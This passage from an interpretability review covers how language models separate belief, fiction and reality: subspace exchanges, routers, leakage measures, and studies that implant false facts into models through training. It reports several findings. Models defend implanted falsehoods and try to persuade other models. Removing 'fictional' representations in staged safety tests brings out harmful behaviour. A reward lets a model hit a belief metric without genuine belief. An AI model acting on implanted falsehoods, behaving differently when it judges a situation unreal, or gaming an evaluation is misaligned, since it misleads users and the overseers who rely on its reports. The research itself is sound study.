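Ida would deny that Canberra is the capital, and her denial would be correct in her world but wrong in the actual one. A researcher could apply the two probes trained on stories like Noor's to these statements. The reader's probe follows the novel if it scores "Adelaide" highest, or what the model learned in training if it scores "Canberra" highest. A third probe, trained with actual truth as its label, would test whether the truth about Canberra can still be decoded from the model's activations while it reads about Adelaide.

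Two cities are enough to produce all eight combinations of the three labels. The capital either stays in Canberra or moves to Perth, Ida is either right or wrong about it, and the statement names one of the two cities. If the capital moves and Ida doesn't hear of it, her belief is false in the novel but actually true, so a model could answer a question about her belief correctly just by recalling real geography. Recalling geography gives the wrong answer if the capital stays in Canberra but someone tricks Ida into thinking it has moved. To give her answer in that story, the model has to set aside both the novel's facts and its own knowledge.

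## A shared value slot and a switch between belief and reality

A capable model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced explain how a model finds the drink Carla poured, but not how it chooses between two colours for one cup. Steele and colleagues propose that a value slot at the colour word holds the colour, and a router at the question selects either the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

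### Distributed alignment search

Copying a whole activation from one input (the donor) into another (the recipient) can show that something among thousands of numbers affects the answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to narrow this down. A property such as colour need not have numbers of its own in the activation, so their method looks for new axes, each a weighted mix of all the numbers, and exchanges only the values along those axes:

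$$h' = h_r + RR^\top (h_d - h_r)$$

Here *h*<sub>r</sub> and *h*<sub>d</sub> are the recipient's and donor's activations. The columns of *R* are the new axes, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by *R*<sup>⊤</sup> gives the difference between the two activations along each axis, and multiplying by *R* turns these differences back into a full-length vector. If the activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 8 axes, the recipient keeps its own values in the other 4,088 dimensions.

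To find the axes, the researcher first decides which answer the model should give for each pair of inputs if the exchanged dimensions held, for example, the colour. Training then adjusts *R* so that the exchange produces these answers, while the model's weights stay fixed. The score is the share of new pairs for which the exchange gives the intended answer.

### A slot that holds a colour

An exchange copies some dimensions of the model's activations from a donor text into a recipient text. For example, the recipient could be "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is" and the donor the same text with "red" instead of "blue". The model would normally complete the recipient with "blue". If it answers "red" after the exchange, the copied dimensions control the colour.

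A model must sometimes infer a belief that the text doesn't state, as in the story where Anna and Ben paint the cup different colours and Carol sees only one of them do it. Steele and colleagues trained one eight-dimensional subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, then tested each on the other kind. They measured transfer as the subspace's effect on the new kind of belief divided by its effect on the kind it was trained on, so a random subspace has a transfer of 0.

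In base models, transfer between stated and inferred beliefs was 0.74 to 0.97, so the two largely share a subspace, although the overlap covers only about three of the eight dimensions. In the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for stated beliefs transferred to inferred beliefs at 0.47, compared with 0.89 in the other direction. Steele and colleagues suggest that tuning adds something specific to inferred beliefs.

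Inferred and stated beliefs enter the slot differently. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, whereas adding a clause about what the believer saw left a stated belief unchanged in 95–100% of cases.

The slot doesn't separate belief from reality either. A subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about the cup's real colour, and vice versa. The average transfer was 95% in Qwen2.5-14B and 89% in Mistral-7B. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 89% from belief to reality and 85% the other way. The result held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B (80–97%) and with materials in place of colours (94%). Intervening on this slot alone would therefore suggest that the model doesn't distinguish belief from reality at all.

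A linear probe at the colour word can still tell whether the colour comes from the clause about belief or the one about reality. In the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, it was perfectly accurate at every layer from 1 to 28. However, the probe may only be detecting the words "believes" and "in reality", which come earlier in the clause. To answer the question, the model needs something that links blue to Anna, and the information the probe reads could be that link. Steele and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses it.

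### Routers that choose whose colour

Exchanging a frame requires a different kind of donor, because one that contains the expected colour could supply the colour itself. Steele and colleagues therefore used donors about another object in another colour. Suppose the recipient is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is", which models usually complete with "red". The donor is "Ben believes the bowl is green", and the exchange takes place at the recipient's last token. The answer then reveals what the exchange copied:

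| Answer after the exchange | What the exchange copied |
|---|---|
| red | nothing that affects the choice |
| green | the donor's colour |
| blue | the donor's frame |

With the learned subspace, the models gave the equivalent of "blue", not "green", in every test. Another subspace switched their answers from belief to reality just as reliably. Both results held in Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with 90 test items per model.

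Exchanging the wrong subspace had at most 28% of the effect of exchanging the right one in any model, and almost none in Mistral and OLMo-2. This suggests that belief and reality are not two settings of one switch. If they were, either subspace should work in both directions, because an exchange copies whichever setting the donor has. Steele and colleagues set 30% as the limit for calling the routers separate, but apparently only after the first runs on Qwen.

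The two routers are also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.19–0.28 between their closest directions. This is weaker evidence, since unrelated directions are usually nearly at right angles too.

The exchanges alone can't show whether the model uses these subspaces when nobody intervenes, so Steele and colleagues removed each router from the activations during an otherwise normal run.

| Model | Question about | Correct normally | Correct without the matching router |
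|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reality | 77% | 2% |

Removing the other router or a random subspace had little effect, so the model does depend on something in these directions. Removing them shifted its answers to questions about reality towards Anna's colour. If the removal only erased the choice of frame, the model should have given the real colour, as models usually do when the question specifies no frame. Setting the router's dimensions to zero may therefore push the model towards the other frame rather than leaving it without one.

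Copying the belief router into a question already about belief should change nothing, but this control failed in Qwen, where the copying sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to donor activations that differ slightly from those the model normally has at such questions. In Mistral, the router's effect in this control was indistinguishable from that of a random subspace.

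### Why the experiments start at 7 billion parameters

Steele and colleagues chose models with at least 7 billion parameters because those with about 3 billion couldn't reliably infer Carol's belief from what she had seen. This threshold depends partly on the prompt. With four worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 87% of such questions correctly, whatever the order of events.

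The examples didn't help the smaller model keep Anna's colour apart from the real one. Instead, it started to rely on the order of the clauses. The same examples raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on that task to 95%. In Qwen at least, the ability to handle conflicting colours seems to appear between these two sizes, though the smaller model may already be able to infer what someone believes.

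### Suppositions, paintings and the past

The companion study by Steele and colleagues replaces Anna's belief with other contexts, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained a subspace to change the colour in one kind of context, such as a supposition, then applied it unchanged to the others. The transfer index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{other} - \text{random}}{\text{own} - \text{random}}$$

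where each term is the share of answers that change as intended. "Own" refers to the context the subspace was trained on, "other" to the remaining contexts, and "random" to a random subspace of the same size. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the shares are about 1.00, 0.83 and 0.37, so the index is 0.46 / 0.63, or 0.73.

| Model | Own context | Other contexts | Index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
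| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | about 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Steele and colleagues decided beforehand to count an index of at least 0.7 as one shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, although individual runs of Qwen and Falcon3 fell below it. A subspace trained on the past also changed answers about the future in 81–90% of cases, compared with about 30% for a random subspace.

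Belief isn't set apart from the other contexts, as formal semantics might lead one to expect. The exception is the painting, the only fictional context in this test. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the rest in all three models. The case for a shared router is therefore weakest for fiction, even though a painting of a green cup is much simpler than a novel.

The transfer could also occur because the subspace carries a colour instead of a choice of frame. Such a subspace should work in every context, because blue is the same colour in a painting and in a belief. Using donors with a different colour rules this out, as in the belief experiments. The companion study reports that control for paintings and for contexts nested in one another, such as a painting inside a belief, but not for the transfers between contexts. The concern is more serious because Pythia, which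 has the highest index, answered at chance when a text contained several contexts and a question named one of them. A router that selects the right context should be hard to find in a model that fails at this task.

### How the shared router fits with two separate ones

The companion study seems to conflict with the finding that belief and reality have separate routers. Steele and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that contexts other than reality share routers with each other, not with reality. A single signal for "not the actual world" would be enough to choose between a painting and reality. If the text also described Anna's belief, that signal could not distinguish the painting from the belief, because both would match it. It is not yet known whether the painting and the belief would have separate routers in such a text.

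Nested contexts, such as a belief set in the past, provide some evidence that routers can be more specific. A text can say "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" and then add what she believes now. In Qwen2.5-14B, the subspace for the colour transferred at 90% or more between her past and present beliefs, so they share a value slot. But in both Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, each router changed only the answers it had been trained to change.

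Steele and colleagues found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting inside someone's belief. The slot transferred at about 89–97% and the routers at no more than 2%. Models also seem to reuse the slot, with a new router, to represent what Anna thinks Ben believes, but the evidence for the reused slot and the evidence for the new router each come from a single model.

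These experiments mostly used larger, instruction-tuned models, so they don't directly contradict the shared router in the 3-billion-parameter models. They also can't show that a nested router has parts for "past" and "belief", because training a subspace to distinguish Alice's past belief from her present one naturally isolates what "used to" adds.

Models separated the outer and inner contexts in nearly every kind of sentence that Steele and colleagues tried, including those with "no longer believes", but often failed to do so with "might believe". When told that Anna believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, they often answered "red" for both contexts.

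### The colour a model reports and the colour it reasons from

An exchange that always changes the colour a model reports may not change the answers that depend on that colour. In another experiment, a text states an object's colour and the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it names. The table shows how often each exchange changed each answer.

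| Subspace trained on | Qwen: colour | Qwen: person | Falcon3: colour | Falcon3: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reported colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| the person named | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

Qwen could thus report a new colour and still apply the rule to the old one. The separation is only partial in Falcon3, and the study used one rule in texts with one context. The result is still a reason to test models on the consequences of a fact as well as with direct questions about it, because a model that correctly says the cup is really red could go on to reason as though it were blue.

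### Whether the learned subspaces are the model's own mechanism

Because training searches for whatever produces the intended answer, it might find a way to control the model that the model never uses. This problem is severe when the search can transform activations in any way, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions that such a search can match any network to any algorithm. They also got perfect scores on a language task from models with random weights. Their proof doesn't apply to searches restricted to linear axes, which is one reason Steele and colleagues use them.

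Linear searches have problems of their own. Geiger and colleagues found that such a search could partly control even a random network whose layers were much larger than its input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an exchange can also work perfectly through a pathway that is inactive in a normal run.

Suppose one number in the activation records the frame but has no effect on the answer, while another could affect the answer but is always 0. If the first number is 1 in the donor and 0 in the recipient, an exchange along the diagonal between the two numbers' axes adds 0.5 to both numbers in the recipient. The second number now changes the answer, although it has no effect in a normal run.

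Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that learned subspaces can also exaggerate an effect. In a small Qwen model that was completing film reviews, exchanging one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as exchanging the entire activation. The effects of separate parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The excess comes largely from training that rewards bigger effects, and Steele and colleagues trained their subspaces this way. They compare their results with random subspaces rather than with an exchange of the whole activation, so a success rate of 100% is weak evidence of how strongly a router normally acts.

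The removal test is the best reply to these objections, because removing a pathway that the model doesn't use shouldn't change its answers. The transfers also help, because a subspace trained on beliefs changed answers about reality, which it wasn't trained to do. For the routers, however, the removal test covers only two models.

A subspace can also be part of the model's mechanism without representing what its name suggests. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with a perfect score that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but it consisted almost entirely of two parts that identified the two words. A router might similarly just identify words such as "believes". However, a router trained with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model tested, and a painting router worked with several wordings too.

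The texts are still very uniform, with short names, a few colours and a handful of templates. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about both belief and reality accurately enough to meet the researchers' standard on only one of five samples of these texts, while the 14-billion-parameter model did so on all five. None of the experiments used natural stories.

### Colours from the text and facts from training

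The results best fit the fourth encoding, in which a model stores values and selects a frame when a question requires one. The slot holds a colour that the model can use to answer either question. The companion study also found that, at a later mention of a cup, the cup's colours were only slightly easier to decode than another object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model therefore seems to retrieve the colour from the original sentence instead of keeping a lasting record of it.

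But storing a colour is different from storing whether a claim is true. Steele and colleagues didn't apply a truth probe to these texts, so a model could store both. Their results count most clearly against the idea that a model keeps only one colour and overwrites it when the context changes, since both colours remain available.

The account is less certain for facts the model learned in training. Both cup colours come from the text, and neither contradicts anything the model learned in training. In the hoax novel, the film set comes from the text, but the model may have to retrieve the Moon from its weights. A router that chooses between two places in the text might not be able to do that. The direction Minder and colleagues found for choosing between text and memory might, but nobody has tested whether it overlaps with the routers.

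*Mechanist* comes closer to this case because its question about the World Cup final contrasts James's belief with a venue that the model has to recall. The paper proposes that mistakes arise when separate computations for different kinds of belief interfere with each other. It identifies attention heads involved in these computations in Pythia and OLMo models, and the effects of removing those heads support the roles it assigns to them. Heads and subspaces are different kinds of component, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the account of a slot and routers.

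Combining the two designs would test this more directly. The recipient could be "James believes the final is held in Los Angeles. James thinks the final is held in", and the donor a statement about the real colour of a bowl. If copying the reality router made the model answer "New Jersey", the router would select stored facts as well as values from the text. If the model still answered "Los Angeles", or named a random city, the router would probably work only when the text supplies both values.

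## When a frame tag keeps pretended content out of sincere answers

The routers that Steele and colleagues found select a colour when a question asks for one. In ordinary use, though, a question about the real world may come long after a story and not mention it. A user might write several chapters of the hoax novel with an assistant, then ask it for help with a school essay on the Moon landing. The model may well have a frame tag for the film set, an internal signal from which one can decode that this content belongs to the novel. But the tag keeps the film set out of the essay only if it affects what the model writes.

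### Measuring leakage

For questions about the actual world, leakage is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{leakage} = P(\text{frame-consistent answer} \mid \text{frame present}) - P(\text{frame-consistent answer} \mid \text{frame absent})$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model where the 1969 landing took place in reality, 100 times after the hoax novel and 100 times without it. After the novel, the model answers "on a film set" 12 times. Without the novel, it gives this answer twice, perhaps because its training data included conspiracy theories. Leakage is then 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10.

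With 100 answers in each condition, the margin of error is about 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.17. A thousand answers in each condition would reduce the margin to about 0.02. As with probes, the comparison also needs a control condition in which an unrelated text of similar length replaces the novel.

An average over many questions can hide a large effect on one of them. If leakage averages 0.10 over ten questions, the novel could be slightly affecting every answer, or completely determining one and not affecting the other nine. The questions should also concern the novel's subject, since the conversations that reversed Lampinen and colleagues' probe mostly did not change its results for generic facts.

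Direct questions aren't enough either. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of indirect test for the false facts they trained into models, which would also work for leakage. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. After the hoax novel, a researcher could ask for a museum's web page about the landing, or an estimate of how much lunar rock laboratories hold. A model could name the right landing place and still get these wrong, just as Qwen reported an object's new colour while applying a rule to the old one.

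### Five conditions

Functional quarantine means that framed content guides answers inside its frame without changing sincere answers outside it. A model that ignored a novel would leak none of its content into sincere answers, but it couldn't help write the next chapter. Any test of quarantine therefore has to include questions about both the novel and the world.

To show that a frame tag produces the quarantine, researchers would need to test five conditions separately:

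| Condition | What it requires in the case of the hoax novel |
|---|---|
| Decodable frame | A probe can tell the novel's claims from the same claims in a newspaper |
| Use | Changing the signal that the probe reads changes the model's answers |
| Unchanged sincere answers | Leakage is close to zero |
| Marked conclusions | If the model infers that the lunar rocks are fakes, it treats this as true only in the novel |
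| Persistence | The separation still holds after the novel ends and the conversation moves on |

A user would notice only failures of the last three. Decodability and use matter to someone who wants to know why the model answers correctly or to monitor the tag for signs that it is about to fail.

### From "decodable" to "quarantined"

It is tempting to conclude from a very accurate probe that the model keeps its fiction separate from its facts. This conclusion depends on six premises, and the probe's accuracy supports only the first of them:

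1. A probe can decode from the activations that "film set" belongs to the novel.
2. The probe reads a signal for the frame itself. It might instead detect a literary style, or a word such as "believes" earlier in the sentence.
3. The model's later computations use this signal.
4. The signal keeps the novel's claims out of sincere answers, and does so strongly enough to outweigh whatever favours them. A signal for fiction might only influence the model's choice of tense or vocabulary.
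5. The signal also covers what follows from the novel. Otherwise "the landing took place on a film set" might stay in the novel while "the lunar rocks are fakes" gets into the essay.
6. The signal is still available when the sincere question comes.

Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag, along with other information, to determine its output. A tag that the model doesn't use does not meet this definition, however accurate it is.

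Their four standards for belief-like representations can also apply to a frame tag. A tag is accurate if it marks the novel's claims and not the newspaper's. It is coherent if, when it marks two claims in the novel, it also marks whatever follows from them together. It is uniform if it works for novels, suppositions and roles alike. The fourth standard, use, matters most here, because a tag could meet the other three and have no effect on sincere answers.

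### Three models that a probe could misjudge

A model could have a frame tag that the rest of the model doesn't use. In such a model, a probe might separate fiction from fact almost perfectly, while leakage was 0.10 and stayed at 0.10 when a researcher removed the tag. The model would meet only the decodability condition. This is plausible because *Legible Failures* found the correct pairing of entities and obligations in models' activations even on trials where the models answered wrongly.

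Another model has no frame tag. It processes "film set" without marking it as fiction. When asked a question, it checks the opening of the text, identifies it as a novel, and answers from what it learned in training, so nothing from the novel leaks into its answers. A researcher who looked for a tag and found none would wrongly predict leakage. This model has functional quarantine, but nobody could monitor it by reading a tag.

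In the last case, the model has a tag and uses it, but the tag depends on the words "a novel" at the top of the text. This works as long as the model can attend to those words. If the whole text later leaves the context window, the novel can't affect the model's answers, because reading doesn't change its weights. But pretended content could get into sincere answers if it is kept without its label. For example, an assistant summarising a long conversation might write "the landing was filmed in a studio" in its notes without saying that this happens in a novel. The same could happen if developers trained a later model on the transcript.

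### Removing the tag

The decisive test is to remove the tag while the model answers and check whether leakage rises and answers about the novel stay correct. In the worked example, the model gives the novel's answer to 12% of sincere questions after reading the novel and to 2% without reading it. Suppose removing the tag raises these figures to 55% and 3%. Leakage, the difference between the two figures, then rises from 0.10 to 0.52, so the tag was preventing 0.42 of it. Removing the tag in the condition without the novel also matters, because it shows how much the removal itself disturbs the model's answers.

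The table shows three possible results, all invented.

| Leakage before → after | Correct answers about the novel before → after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.52 | 94% → 93% | The tag was keeping the novel out of sincere answers |
| 0.10 → 0.10 | 94% → 93% | The tag wasn't needed, or another signal replaced it |
| 0.10 → 0.52 | 94% → 50% | The removal may have damaged the model's grasp of the text |

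The researcher should compare the effect with that of random directions, and should also check that the removal doesn't simply push the model into the novel's frame. That may have happened when Steele and colleagues removed the router for reality.

Nobody seems to have run this test on a story. The closest result comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). In safety tests that put a model in a staged situation, its activations sometimes contained representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. This suggests that a signal for unreality affected how the model behaved. But the signal concerned whether the situation was real, and the tests measured behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a similar signal keeps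 a novel's claims out of factual answers.

### Falsehoods in the prompt and in the weights

Slocum and colleagues found that models held on to a false claim more firmly when they had learned it in training than when it was given in a system prompt, even the most persuasive of 20 prompts. The trained models mostly kept the claim when a second model argued against it over four turns, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Giving a trained model more time to think hardly helped. Once its reasoning had started from one version of the facts, it switched to the other in at most 10% of cases.

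One of the prompts told the model to pretend that a false claim was true and to answer every question accordingly. The model did this well on ordinary questions, but much less well when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The pretence had evidently not replaced the model's own assessment. This supports quarantine for claims in a prompt, but the model recovered its assessment only when given an explicit instruction, which a student asking for help with an essay wouldn't give.

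An ordinary truth probe would not have distinguished the two groups. For most claims, it scored the false version as true and the true version as false, whether the claim was in the prompt or in the model's weights. So a high truth score for a claim in a prompt doesn't show that the model will defend that claim.

Slocum and colleagues therefore also trained probes specifically to find the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 through training, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on statements about the remaining one. They included true implanted facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts had been implanted. The probes still identified most of the falsehoods, but they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended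 and three of the five about earlier events.

This probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted falsehoods a little like suppositions, which would be a kind of frame tag. But the training documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that style. Whatever it detected didn't keep the falsehoods out of sincere answers. In the experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, models acted on and defended many claims of the same kinds that the probe could identify in the smaller model. If the larger model has the same signal, this is an example of a frame tag that sincere answers don't use.

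### Training on text marked as untrue

Training a model on a novel changes its weights, unlike putting the novel in a prompt. Developers train models on enormous amounts of fiction, most of it labeled as fiction on the cover, so it matters whether a label is enough to stop a model from learning the content as fact.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a warning at the top of every training document. One version said that someone had made up the document to give language models a false belief. Another also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. A third described each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's acceptance of claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, but made little or no difference to its acceptance of more plausible ones.

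When asked whether documents with these warnings were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false. It could therefore identify the frame of each document, but it still learned the content as fact. Training rewards a model for predicting the text after the warning, and learning the false claim improves that prediction whether or not the text is labelled.

An instruction to pretend had a stronger effect, but it worked completely only in chats. The researchers generated conversations in which the assistant repeats the false claim, and began each one with a system prompt that called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. They removed this prompt before testing. The table compares the combinations.

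| Training text | With a warning only | With an instruction to pretend |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Only claims that contradict basic knowledge lose ground | Those claims fail, and others weaken on one of the tests |
| Chats | Only claims that contradict basic knowledge lose ground | The model accepts none of the claims |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that, because of the pretence, training modified a role and didn't change how the model answers in its normal character. This fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that persona fine-tuning barely changed truth scores, while emergent misalignment changed them much more. It remains a hypothesis because nobody has looked inside these models for a division between the role and the normal character.

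Another possible explanation is that the system prompt contained the whole false story, so the model could have learned to copy its answers from there without storing anything. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the longer warning on the documents also summarised the story, and the model still learned the plausible claims from those documents.

Experiments by Sutradhar and Roger also show that training can lead a model to believe a fact outside its intended context. They wanted a model to accept a false fact only when it appears in a tag in the prompt. Training on tagged documents alone wasn't enough. Without the tag, the model still scored 0.56 for belief in the false facts, and up to 0.77 at faster learning rates. They fixed the problem by adding ordinary instructions, paired with the original model's answers, that had no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one. At the slowest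 learning rate they tested, the model's belief without the tag then stayed at its level before this training. The separation therefore depended on examples of how to answer when the frame is absent, which training on novels alone wouldn't provide.

A marker can also change how often a model mentions content without changing whether the model accepts it. Slocum and colleagues noticed that models mentioned their implanted facts in odd places. For example, a model trained on a false account of a drug's approval brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Putting a meaningless marker before each training document and mixing in ordinary web pages removed most of these intrusions, but the models still believed the claims about as firmly as before. Counting how often a model mentions a novel's content unprompted would therefore underestimate leakage.

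These studies cover generated documents and chats about single claims. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a model on labelled novels, or that gave it fiction in a prompt and measured leakage with a matched control.

### Reading words for falsity with the Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to detect words for falsity inside a model. This method, from Gurnee and colleagues, shows which words an activation tends to make a model say, immediately or later.

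To build the lens, one changes the activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* very slightly and calculates how the final layer's activations change at that token and at each later token *t*′. These rates of change form a matrix, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over many tokens and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

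To read a new activation, one multiplies it by the average matrix, rescales the result, and applies *W*<sub>U</sub>, the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. A softmax then turns these scores into proportions that add up to one. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves what the activation generally makes a model likely to say.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to count to five while introspecting. The lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", although neither was in the prompt or the reply. The lens can show only single-token words, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

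A probe finds whatever separates two groups of texts, while the lens finds directions that affect a model's output on average. A word in the lens is therefore slightly better evidence than a probe result that the model can use the information. To show that the information affected the answer in a particular conversation, one would have to change it inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

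Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten words indicated falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents. The table shows the average count at the end of the tag that contains the fact, before the model begins to answer.

| Model | Content of the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | a false fact | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | a true fact | 0.007 |
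| Trained on one false fact | that fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | a different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | a false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | a true fact | 0.010 |

The original model marks a false claim as soon as it has read it, without needing a later question. This timing is evidence against the idea that it only stores values and computes every verdict on demand.

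The training that removed the mark inside the tag also weakened it elsewhere. When false statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model but 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models. Teaching a model to accept claims in one setting may therefore make it less critical of claims in others.

A mark for falsity isn't quite a frame tag, though. It shows that a claim conflicts with what the model has learned, so it should be absent from the hoax novel's true statements, such as that the landing was in 1969. A false claim in a newspaper would presumably get the mark too. Gurnee and colleagues report something closer to a frame tag. After post-training, a Claude model playing another character had activations that marked its own replies as fictional.

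To test whether the mark is related to behaviour, Sutradhar and Roger had a user object twice to each of 80 false facts. The original model still asserted the fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% and 55% for two trained versions in which the mark had almost disappeared. The evidence is weaker within a single model. In the first trained version, the strength of the mark for a fact didn't predict whether the model would keep asserting it (AUROC 0.47). In the second, it did to some extent (AUROC 0.79). Training may have removed the mark and, separately, made the models keep asserting false facts. Nobody has removed the mark from the original model to test whether it then accepts the claims.

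### Hogwarts and the Ondari River

Fine-tuning a model on documents that present nonexistent things as fact might also damage its general ability to tell what is real. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with 48 fictional entities, each paired with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. Half of the fictional entities were famous, and half had invented names that no model could have read about, such as the Ondari River. They asked questions such as "Is the Ondari River real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities that the model would continue "It is" with "real" or with "fictional". *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) makes a similar comparison of real, fictional and made-up entities.

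The separation score is the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect model gets 1.

| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented names | Probability of "real" for invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

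Training a model on a single false fact made it far more willing to accept unrelated made-up things as real, while its confidence in real things hardly changed. The leakage measure would miss this effect because it counts only answers that agree with the framed content. For example, a model trained on the hoax novel might answer every question about the Moon correctly but still be more willing to believe in a river that doesn't exist.

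### Belief scores as training targets

Sutradhar and Roger trained a second version of their model on tagged documents, then rewarded it for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. They warn that this version's belief rates are harder to trust, because the belief rate, their main measure, counts exactly the responses that the reward encourages. The rewards could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it accepts the fact.

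Some of their failed attempts show how this can happen. At a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a perfect belief rate. In another run, which required a minimum length of reasoning, 17% of the responses that passed weren't genuine cases of belief. The results are more credible because the published tests use different kinds of question from the training and the reward didn't use the Jacobian lens, but some doubt remains.

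A model that writes "the provided facts state" is attributing the claim to the prompt, which can be a sign that it is keeping the claim separate from what it takes to be true. This habit may be harder to train out of larger models. After training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on about 90% of the tagged facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

The same caution would apply to a developer who trained a model to have low leakage. If every training question began with "In reality", the model could learn to use stored facts only when it sees those words. Its measured leakage would drop to zero, but it could still include details from the film set when asked for a museum web page. The developer would have to measure leakage on kinds of request not used in training, and repeat the removal test to see whether the original tag still affects the model's answers.
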